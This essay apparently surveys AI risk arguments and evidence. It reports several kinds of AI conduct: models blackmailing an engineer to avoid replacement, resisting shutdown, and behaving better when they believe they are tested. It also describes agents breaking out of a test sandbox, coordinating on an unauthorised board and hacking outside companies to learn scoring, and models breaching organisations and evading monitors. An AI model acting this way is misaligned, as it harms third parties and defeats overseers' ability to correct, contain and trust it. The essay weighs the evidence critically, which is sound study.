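I. J. Good expected machines to surpass people rapidly once they could improve their own designs. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for signs of this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their estimate that, by October 2026, the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty, to the use of AI in research, and found that staff still used AI mainly as an assistant.

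Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it would help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published richer data and found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress on a similar measure. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic. So AI is probably speeding up AI research, but a runaway process is still a forecast.

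The forecasts vary widely. Daniel Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, sees a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones notes that even most people who worry about such risks expect them in a few years rather than a few months. Russell puts general-purpose AI one to four years away, according to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*. The median expert forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is 2050, assuming general-purpose AI arrives before 2100.

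Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder than doing most office work acceptably. On present evidence, machines are far better than nearly everyone at some mathematics but worse than ordinary employees at some office work. Russell's claim that machines will overtake people has come partly true. But his claim is about the abilities that confer power, and nobody has shown that machines exceed humans at all of these. If they do so later than expected, people will have more time to prepare, but the claim will not have been false.

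### Models that blackmailed the person replacing them

In a test that Anthropic reported in May 2025, its new model Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at an invented company and read the company's emails. It learned from them that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic had instructed the model to consider how its actions would affect its goals in the long term. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs even when it read that its replacement was more capable and shared its values.

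A month later Aengus Lynch and colleagues, in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), tried a similar scenario on 16 models from several companies. The model managed a company's email and had orders to promote American competitiveness. It learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down at five that afternoon. The results for some of the models differed widely:

| Model | Share of runs in which it tried blackmail |
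|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (adapted scenario) | 12% |
| o3 (adapted scenario) | 9% |
| o4-mini (adapted scenario) | 1% |

The researchers adapted the scenario partly because o3 and o4-mini had often misunderstood the original, so those rates are not strictly comparable with the others.

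Critics called the scenarios contrived, and in some ways they were. The researchers left the model little choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement, and they put the secret right next to the threat. In fiction, a secret that turns up early usually matters later, so a model that had learned from many stories might have continued this one. Lynch and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, and said they knew of no such behaviour outside tests.

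They also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. One would expect the opposite if it had been playing a part in an obvious fiction. However, a model's stated belief may not determine its behaviour, and the runs where it mentioned a test may have differed in other ways.

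*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research of this kind to the ape-language projects of the 1970s. Researchers in those projects taught chimpanzees to sign, and some read human meanings into striking anecdotes. When Herbert Terrace reviewed film of his chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of the signs copied what the teacher had just done. Summerfield and colleagues want AI studies to use better controls and to be more careful about attributing human motives. Lynch and colleagues did run controls, and found almost no blackmail when the model faced neither a threat nor a conflict over goals.

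### Whether the models wanted to survive

On 14 November 2026 Russell cited tests of this kind at a summit in India. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* quotes him saying "we know for a fact" that AI systems have a very strong instinct for self-preservation. He gave the same explanation he had given the Senate, that systems trained on human writing pick up human objectives, and called them "imitation humans".

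This differs from his argument in *Human Compatible* that a machine told to fetch coffee needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. By that argument, the machine should not resist being replaced by one that fetches coffee better, since the coffee will still arrive. Yet Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail even when its replacement shared its values. Imitation explains that result better than the coffee argument does, but so does the possibility that the model was following the conventions of a story.

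Confusion about instructions could explain the results of another well-known test more simply than a wish to survive. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when instructed to allow it. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind stated explicitly that the shutdown took priority over the problems, the models they tested stopped interfering. A model with a strong wish to survive should have resisted anyway. Palisade later found other models that still interfered despite clear instructions, so confusion cannot be the whole explanation.

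Russell's "for a fact" is therefore too strong. The tests show that some models will act against the people in charge when threatened with replacement, but not why they do so. The reason hardly matters to the engineer, because a blackmailing email does the same harm whether the model fears death or is acting out a plot. It matters more to the developer, who could fix confusion with better instructions but might have to change the training data to remove a habit copied from people.

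Russell also described how machines might defend themselves on a much larger scale. In his scenario, reported by Mint, AI systems shut down American air traffic control for several weeks. When the government tries to take them offline, they take over the internet. People could regain control by shutting the internet down, but this would cost tens of trillions of dollars and perhaps kill millions of people, because supply chains would collapse. The machines are powerful partly because people depend on the internet, much as Pizarro was safe from Atahualpa's army while he held the emperor captive.

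The 2025 tests don't show that a model could do this. The models threatened one fictional man, using an email account the researchers had given them and a secret the researchers had left for them to find. Almost any office worker could have done the same. The tests are better evidence of what models would do with access than of whether superior intelligence would let them gain it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

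In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack in an environment that was supposed to isolate them. Their task did not include attacking anyone outside that environment.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. *Mother Jones* describes the incident as a prominent example of models putting a good score ahead of what their designers wanted.

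This resembles the Midas problem more than a bid for power. OpenAI wanted to learn how capable the agents were and used a score to measure that. Training had rewarded the agents for scoring well, so information about the scoring was useful to them whether or not OpenAI wanted them to have it. METR had to infer the agents' motives from what they did and wrote, and a model's written reasoning does not always reveal what caused its behaviour. But if METR is right, Pinker and LeCun were looking for the wrong warning sign, because the agents did serious harm without any evident wish to dominate.

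The agents' numbers and their message board mattered as much as their individual skill. People had tried to deny them any way to share what they learned, but the agents made one. With 1,200 agents, a break-in can happen even if each agent is unlikely to succeed. About 500 did not take part, which is a reason not to treat all of them as part of one conspiracy.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them, which it could do because it still controlled the computers they were running on.

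Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argue in *MIT Technology Review* that the hacking incidents of 2026 were fundamentally security failures, and that talk of a "rogue model" shifts responsibility from a company to its product. They are right about responsibility, since OpenAI chose to run the agents and failed to isolate them. But the gorilla problem remains. If people ever lose control of a more capable system, somebody's carelessness will very likely have contributed, so a safe arrangement has to withstand some carelessness.

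Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Three Anthropic models, one of them unreleased, had broken into real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. The incidents dated back to April. Malicious software from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

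### Pauses and a cancelled release

The companies responded partly by stopping work. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused training its most advanced models and moved resources into safety. The company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

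On 20 September another OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out harder routes.

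The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found a further flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards on its live systems, but the reviewers had not verified this. The attack on Hugging Face was not an isolated lapse, since OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

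OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Information reported that the model was deceptive, and Reuters reported that it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The series has continued, and Hong has already tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Failing a safety test is a good reason to withhold a model, but passing one is weaker evidence that its successor is safe, because a model may behave better when it concludes that it is being tested. Claude Opus 4 behaved much better in the runs where it reached that conclusion.

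Developers can evidently still stop their systems, even when stopping costs them money. OpenAI's orders took effect because people carried them out, as with Charles V's orders in Mexico. But both companies decided for themselves when to stop and when to start again. Outside reviewers also depend on the companies' permission. Mother Jones reports that six METR staff will have access to Anthropic's premises and researchers, much as employees do. Anthropic has compared such reviewers to bank examiners, but bank examiners work under far stricter rules on independence.

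Some of the agents' mistakes also helped people catch them. Russell told ERR that agents stealing inside information have so far been as naive as children robbing a bank, and that it is only a matter of time before they hide their tracks well enough. If he is right, the success of the 2026 pauses is little evidence that people could control a system that can foresee an investigation, plan reliably over months and conceal what it is doing. The gorilla problem is hardest with such a system, which nobody has yet tried to control.

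The evidence suggests that machines can cause trouble before they surpass people in general ability. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a generation that still failed at much ordinary office work, but they were good enough at one thing, there were many of them, and they had connections to the outside world that their owner had not noticed.

### Influence without force

An AI could gain power by persuading people as well as by breaking into computers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had worried that a machine might talk its owner out of pressing the off switch. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert human persuaders in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money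 donations.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. The models appeared to persuade people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A listener with time could check any one claim, but would struggle to check dozens during a conversation.

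These results are better evidence than the blackmail tests for Russell's claim that greater ability can bring control. In those tests, the researchers gave the model the secret it could use against the executive. A persuasive system could obtain money, access or allies from people who had not planned to help it. Such allies can matter more than weapons, as they did for Cortés. The system could also talk to millions of people at once, which no human canvasser can do.

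But the models in these studies were pursuing aims researchers had given them, so the results do not show that a model would use persuasion to gain influence for itself. Persuading someone to donate is also much easier than persuading a company to give up the ability to shut a model down, which would usually require agreement from several people, including some whose job is to refuse such requests. Those people would be a weaker safeguard if they relied on the same model for advice.

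## Losing autonomy gradually, without a takeover

A machine would not need to persuade anyone to leave it on if switching it off would do too much harm. A hospital that let AI systems run its pharmacy, rota and records could still turn them off, but patients might die, so its managers would leave them on. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society as a whole without any machine seizing power or even wanting it. This could happen in much the same way as in the hospital, through a long series of sensible decisions to let machines do more.

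### Why institutions serve people

Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people control them deliberately, by voting, suing and choosing what to buy. They also do so because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a religion or a television series needs an audience that will tell others about it. Even a selfish king had a reason to keep his subjects fed, because hungry peasants grew less grain and paid less tax.

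Kulveit and colleagues expect this need to weaken as AI gets better at human work. Suppose a law firm replaces half its junior lawyers with AI systems and cuts its fees. Its rivals lose clients until they do the same. As this happens across the economy, workers earn a smaller share of income and a strike does less damage. The government collects more of its revenue from companies that own AI systems, and may use such systems in place of clerks, police officers and soldiers who could have refused an order. Elections may continue, but voters have less power to make a government accept the result.

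Culture also changes as AI systems write more of what people read and make up more of their companions. In the past, a creed that forbade work would have died out along with its followers. If machines did the work, a society could keep going under a creed that was very bad for its members.

### Governments that do not need taxpayers

Some governments already depend on income that doesn't come from their citizens' work. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. In Saudi Arabia, oil pays for much of what the state does, so it does not tax its citizens' wages, and it has never held a national election. A government that depends on taxes has to bargain with its taxpayers, because they can hide their income, strike or leave. Oil takes only a small workforce to extract, and an oil-funded state can hire foreigners to do it.

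*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies this comparison to AI, arguing that governments that raised most of their money from AI capital would lose their reason to look after citizens. As evidence, it claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens get free healthcare and many have comfortable government jobs. But Saudi citizens have prospered without gaining the power to remove their government, so people can be well off and still have very little political influence.

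Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed a field that had produced hundreds of studies since 2001. He found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption, and helps start violent conflicts in poor and middle-income countries.

This supports the comparison with AI less than it seems to. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that scholars use "resource curse" for several effects, including regimes becoming less democratic and autocracies surviving longer. Ross's finding is about autocracies surviving longer, whereas the AI scenario also needs democracies to stop being democratic. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and has remained one. In 2005 the political scientist Michael Herb estimated how poor oil states would have been without oil, then estimated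 the usual level of democracy in countries that poor. He concluded that oil had done negligible net harm to democracy.

There is also some doubt about why oil would have this effect. A common explanation is that people watch a government more closely when it spends their taxes. *Taxation without Representation?* (2017) tested this with identical experiments on large, representative samples in Ghana and Uganda. People could sign petitions and donate money to support scrutiny of government spending. About half did, and people were no more likely to do so for taxes than for oil revenue or foreign aid. The later journal version, *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes*, suggests that people in these countries may feel they own all public money, and may barely notice taxes hidden in shop prices. *Owning It* found that a stronger feeling of ownership led people to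 demand more accountability.

Citizens might therefore watch AI revenue closely if they regarded it as theirs. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) gives the example of Norway, which puts its oil revenue into a public fund for long-term investment. But Norway controlled the oil under its own seabed. A country that rents its AI systems from companies in California would find it much harder to claim a share of those companies' profits.

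The experiments in Ghana and Uganda also measured what citizens demand, not whether a government has to listen. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced well over $100 billion of new spending on wages, housing and benefits. He didn't need his subjects' taxes, but he had reason to fear a revolt. A ruler in that position has to consider whether his soldiers would fire on their neighbours, and AI soldiers could remove that worry. The oil states therefore show only part of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, because their rulers still need people to keep them in power.

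### When wages rise and influence falls

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models how automation would affect public finances in the European Union, using tax data and national accounts from 2023. In the main version of the model, companies can obtain unlimited capital at a constant cost. Automation then raises output and wages but lowers the share of income that goes to workers. European governments rely heavily on taxing work, so this lower share shrinks their tax base, which causes nearly all the extra pressure on public budgets.

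An example with invented numbers shows how people could become richer and less important at the same time. In it, wages are taxed at 40 per cent and income from capital at 20 per cent.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 250 |
| Wages | 60 | 75 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 175 |
| Tax from wages | 24 | 30 |
| Tax from capital | 8 | 35 |
| Total tax as a share of national income | 32% | 26% |
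| Share of tax that comes from wages | 75% | 46% |

Workers earn 25 per cent more, and the government collects twice as much money, but the share that comes from workers has fallen from three-quarters to less than half. A finance minister who once had to worry mostly about millions of employees now has to worry more about the owners of capital. If she raised the tax on capital to pay for better services, the government would depend on those owners even more.

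### How losses spread, and what might stop them

Kulveit and colleagues think losses in one area would cause losses in others. Workers with less money can pay for fewer campaigns, so governments do less to protect their jobs, and workers lose more income. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of their profits promoting the idea that replacing people is progress, and voters who accept it will elect politicians who remove the remaining limits.

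How much influence people lose in total depends on how strongly a loss in one area causes losses in another. Suppose automation initially reduces people's economic influence by 10 points. For each point they lose in the economy, they lose half a point in politics, and for each point they lose in politics, they lose another half a point in the economy. The total economic loss is then 10 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or about 13 points. If each point lost led to a full point lost in the other area, the losses would continue until people had no influence left. But if each point lost in politics provoked a backlash that won back half a point in the economy, the total economic loss would be 10 ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 8 points.

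Nobody has measured these effects. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only the feedback that makes things worse. He says their scenario has society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although disruptive technological change has repeatedly produced organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, as did farm labourers with threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI and demanded rules on its use. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently, so a loss of influence in one place need not become global.

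Jedlička is right that the scenario needs an account of why people would put up with it. But his examples also show that resistance is more effective when the people resisting are hard to replace. The screenwriters won concessions because the studios could not yet make their programmes without them. The machine-breakers could be replaced, and the government sent thousands of soldiers against them and hanged some of them. Jedlička says their direct impact was often short-lived. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people become less able to resist as their work is needed less, so a revolt that would have succeeded early might fail later.

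People may also become less inclined to resist. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly. The paper suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams are more productive but their human members let the AI shape their judgements, important work could drift away from human values while humans still appeared to be doing it.

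### Enfeeblement and "The Machine Stops"

Russell worries that people will hand the running of their civilisation to machines, which he calls enfeeblement. This could happen even if every institution and every machine stays loyal to them. Knowledge has so far survived only because each generation taught it to the next. Russell estimates that humans have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, and he fears that if this teaching lapsed, the loss would be hard to reverse.

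His literary example is E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops". People live alone in underground rooms, where a global Machine supplies food, air and music and lets them talk through screens. They regard direct experience as vulgar and eventually worship the Machine. Even its technicians understand only small parts of it, so people serve it with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". When the music begins to falter, they complain to a committee, then get used to the fault. Next, the system that repairs the Machine breaks down, and finally the whole Machine stops. Most people die because they can't live without it.

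Forster's Machine has no goals and never fights anyone. The people who depend on it lose their autonomy because they no longer know how to do anything for themselves, so Russell's design for deferential machines would not prevent this loss. Russell proposes a cultural movement that would teach people to value ability and independence, and compares it to the military ethos of ancient Sparta. Sparta is a strange model for a free society, since its citizens could train all day only because enslaved people grew their food.

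### Evidence that AI users lose skills

A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after they started using AI to spot growths. The share of patients in whom they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The doctors were experienced, so the result suggests that people can lose a skill they have practised for years. But the study was not randomised, so differences between patients or heavier workloads could explain part of the fall.

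Randomised experiments have mostly tested learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students different kinds of mathematics help. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students with no chatbot, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and largely avoided the drop in exam scores. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a similar experiment with 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use AI did not finish the task significantly faster, and they scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for the others. Programmers who asked the AI to explain things learned more than those who just had it write the code.

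These studies lasted for hours or months, so they can't show what would happen to a civilisation over generations. Encouragingly, they do suggest that the harm depends on how people use AI. Losing a skill is often harmless. Most people can't navigate by the stars and don't need to. Losing the skills needed to check the machine is more dangerous. A doctor who has become worse at spotting growths is also less likely to notice when the AI misses one.

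AI developers are in a similar position in their own work. In June 2026 Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and the figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. Today's researchers are less dependent on AI than Forster's characters are on the Machine, since they learned their trade without AI and can still judge most of the results. Their successors may have less practice, yet everyone else would rely on them to notice faults.

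### Whether owners and advisers would prevent it

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that most people may stop earning wages, but objects that humans own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, cheap copying could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, or governments could tax them. Davidson therefore expects economic power to become concentrated among a few humans rather than pass to AI systems.

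For most people, this difference may not matter much. The richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of household-owned shares. People without shares would depend on what the owners or the state chose to give them, so the stronger party in Russell's fourth claim would be other people with machines. Owners also depend on the state to protect their property. If the state takes their investments or stops protecting them, people who live entirely on those investments have nothing left, whereas a worker who loses her savings can earn more.

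Davidson's other main objection is that leaders would see the danger coming. If developers can make AI systems truthful and loyal to the people they serve, presidents and chief executives will have superintelligent assistants that warn them when they are about to lose control. Only a few governments and companies would have to coordinate, and their leaders would have strong selfish reasons to do so. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite having such systems is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

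A warning helps only if the person who receives it is able to act on it. Suppose two rival groups have equally good AI. The first tells its systems to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The second gives the same instruction but adds that its humans must stay in charge. If that condition slows the second group down and only the more powerful group survives, the first group wins, and its humans may no longer be in charge. But real competition is rarely so harsh. Companies survive for years without being the most efficient, and OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in 2026 even though it hurt them.

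Kulveit doubts that the people formally in charge would keep real power. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how the government raises or spends it. AI systems could likewise serve a ministry or a company instead of the person in charge of it. But British kings noticed that they were losing power, which weakens the example. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled an invasion in 1688. Leaders who saw that they were losing power would probably fight for it too, with help from their AI advisers.

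Davidson's notes also describe a better version of the scenario he criticises, in which about twenty leading AI companies compete and people come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. Those who worry about the trend use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. If cautious owners' wealth grew by 5 per cent a year and careless owners' by 10 per cent, the cautious would go from half of their combined wealth to about 28 per cent in 20 years. Everyone in this version can still get a truthful adviser, but fewer and fewer people want one. Davidson finds it more convincing than he had expected, though it depends on AI systems staying slightly misaligned even while millions of them work on alignment.

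### Whether human work would keep its value

Economists have a more optimistic reply based on comparative advantage, the principle behind Salib and Goldstein's example of a lawyer who pays an accountant to do her taxes. It implies that even if machines did every job better, people would still have something to sell as long as computing power was scarce.

Comparative advantage guarantees that people can gain from trade, but not that they can live on what they earn. If an AI system can do an hour of somebody's work for $2 of computing power, nobody has much reason to pay her more than $2. Horses had a comparative advantage too, but the United States went from about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 to only about 3 million by 1960, because for most jobs a horse's work was no longer worth the cost of keeping it. People have protections that horses lacked, including votes and property, but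 these don't depend on the value of people's work, so they don't support the reply's claim that comparative advantage will protect people.

The European model suggests that wages may not collapse. But Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with how much institutions need people. In the example above, workers became less important to the government even though they earned more after automation.

Past automation also gives some grounds for optimism. Farming employed around 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2 per cent today, yet ordinary Americans have more political influence than they did then. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to move into new work, much of it controlling AI systems. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of sudden mass unemployment. However, the workers who left the farms went to factories and offices that needed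 them, and factory workers soon formed unions. The precedent is reassuring only if AI also leaves enough jobs in which people are hard to replace.

### Dependence on gorillas' terms

Davidson argues that handing decisions to AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. An airline passenger controls where she is going although she can't fly the plane. But she chose the flight, and she can choose another airline next time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence on machines amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic way to get it back.

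By that test, most of what has happened so far is reversible. A school can take chatbots out of its lessons, and a company can hire junior lawyers again while it still has senior ones to train them. The scenario becomes more serious when reversal takes longer than people can wait, as in Forster's story, where nobody alive knows how to grow food.

The gradual scenario does not need Russell's assumption that one party is much more intelligent. Machines only have to be good and cheap enough to replace people in most jobs. Vinding, in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, adds that machines could come to dominate over many decades, or even centuries, with power spread across many systems. This fits the history of gorillas better than a sudden takeover does, since no single human mind defeated them and the loggers and miners who took over their forests mostly wanted timber and minerals.

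Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will lose their incentive to protect people once they no longer gain much from having a healthy, educated and content population. People would then lose the kind of protection that tourism gives mountain gorillas. But gorillas did not build the tourist industry and cannot influence its rules. People wrote the tax laws, company charters and constitutions that would have to change, and voters in many countries can still alter the rules under which companies are replacing workers.

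## Proposals to forbid superintelligence or require proof of safety

Unlike gorillas, which had no say in whether humans would evolve, people can still decide whether to build machines more intelligent than themselves. The most direct answer to the gorilla problem is therefore not to build them, as Butler's fictional country banned its machinery. Milder proposals would let companies continue development, but more slowly or only after proving that their systems are safe.

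### Russell's doubts about a ban

In 2019 Russell doubted that a ban on general AI research could be enforced, because officials would have to police ideas on whiteboards and research on harmless tools, which often advances general AI too. A successful ban would also deprive people of whatever AI research might teach them about human intelligence. He expected the money at stake to outweigh any philosopher's objections, and concluded that if ending progress in AI is the only solution to the gorilla problem, "it isn't going to be solved".

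The money at stake, thousands of trillions of dollars, explains why companies would resist a ban, but it is a poor argument against one, because the machine would be worth little to people who had lost control of it. The difficulty of policing research done on whiteboards is a more serious objection, though it has become weaker since 2019. Training the most capable models now takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and inspectors could find the very large data centres that house them even if they couldn't tell a dangerous equation from a harmless one. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports that analysts expected American capital spending on AI to exceed $600 billion this year.

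More efficient algorithms could gradually remove this advantage. If research halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, a system that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 10²² in ten years, roughly a thousandth as many, and far more people could afford to train it. *Why a research ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, therefore argues for banning research into such algorithms too. It gives the example of a single 2017 paper that started the boom in language models.

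Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Russell that no law can stop scientists from thinking, and they conclude that governments should act while training still needs special hardware. This is a reasonable answer to Russell, but a law against working on certain algorithms would restrict free inquiry much more than a law about data centres.

### The statement of October 2025

In October 2025 Russell nevertheless signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which asks governments to forbid superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable. The first people to sign included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Prince Harry, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist (Hardin, 2026,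 *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). More than 71,000 people have now signed.

The signatories disagree about what they signed. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The prohibition's effect depends on whether anyone can meet its conditions. It would work like a safety test if scientists could agree within five years that a design was safe, but it would be a ban if they never agreed. Russell later said that perfect alignment is unattainable. If he is right, a ban is the more likely outcome, unless scientists would accept something less than perfection.

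Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, objected that the statement was too vague for anyone to turn into policy. The conditions do leave a lot open. A government would have to decide how many dissenters a "broad consensus" can include, since Yann LeCun and Hinton disagree about whether the danger is serious at all. The statement also defines superintelligence as significantly outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but Hardin's announcement uses "most", a standard that a machine could meet years earlier.

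The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), 64 per cent thought that developers should suspend work on superhuman AI until somebody proves it safe, or that governments should ban it outright. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 per cent who supported unregulated development, which would include people who want only ordinary regulation. The poll shows that many Americans are worried, but not that they would support a particular law.

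### A bill to ban superintelligence

Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that bills in both the US and the UK seek a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill in September 2026 (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). It defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*).

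The ban would be permanent, so the bill is stricter than the statement Russell signed. The bill would also temporarily halt work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. By outside estimates, GPT-4, released in 2023, used about twice that many, so the pause would cover all the leading models. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Anyone who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

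Counting operations makes the law easier to obey, because a company can estimate the number before training but can't know in advance whether the resulting system could disempower humanity. The rest of the pause is less well designed. A government could prolong it by leaving posts in the new department empty. The pause would also bar developers from modifying or fine-tuning the covered systems, which would stop some safety research.

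Both versions of the bill are still in committee. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari urged her party to make a pause and a ban its first priorities (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). But unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so supporters will have to reintroduce theirs, and Trump could veto it. His Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a licence before releasing new models.

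During the midterms, American voters also approved about 33 local measures restricting data centres. Landes warns against reading these as votes on superintelligence, since voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

### Proof before release

Russell prefers to put the burden of proof on developers. In his 2023 statement to the Senate forum, he wrote that developers should have to show regulators rigorously that a system is safe before releasing it, as makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power stations do.

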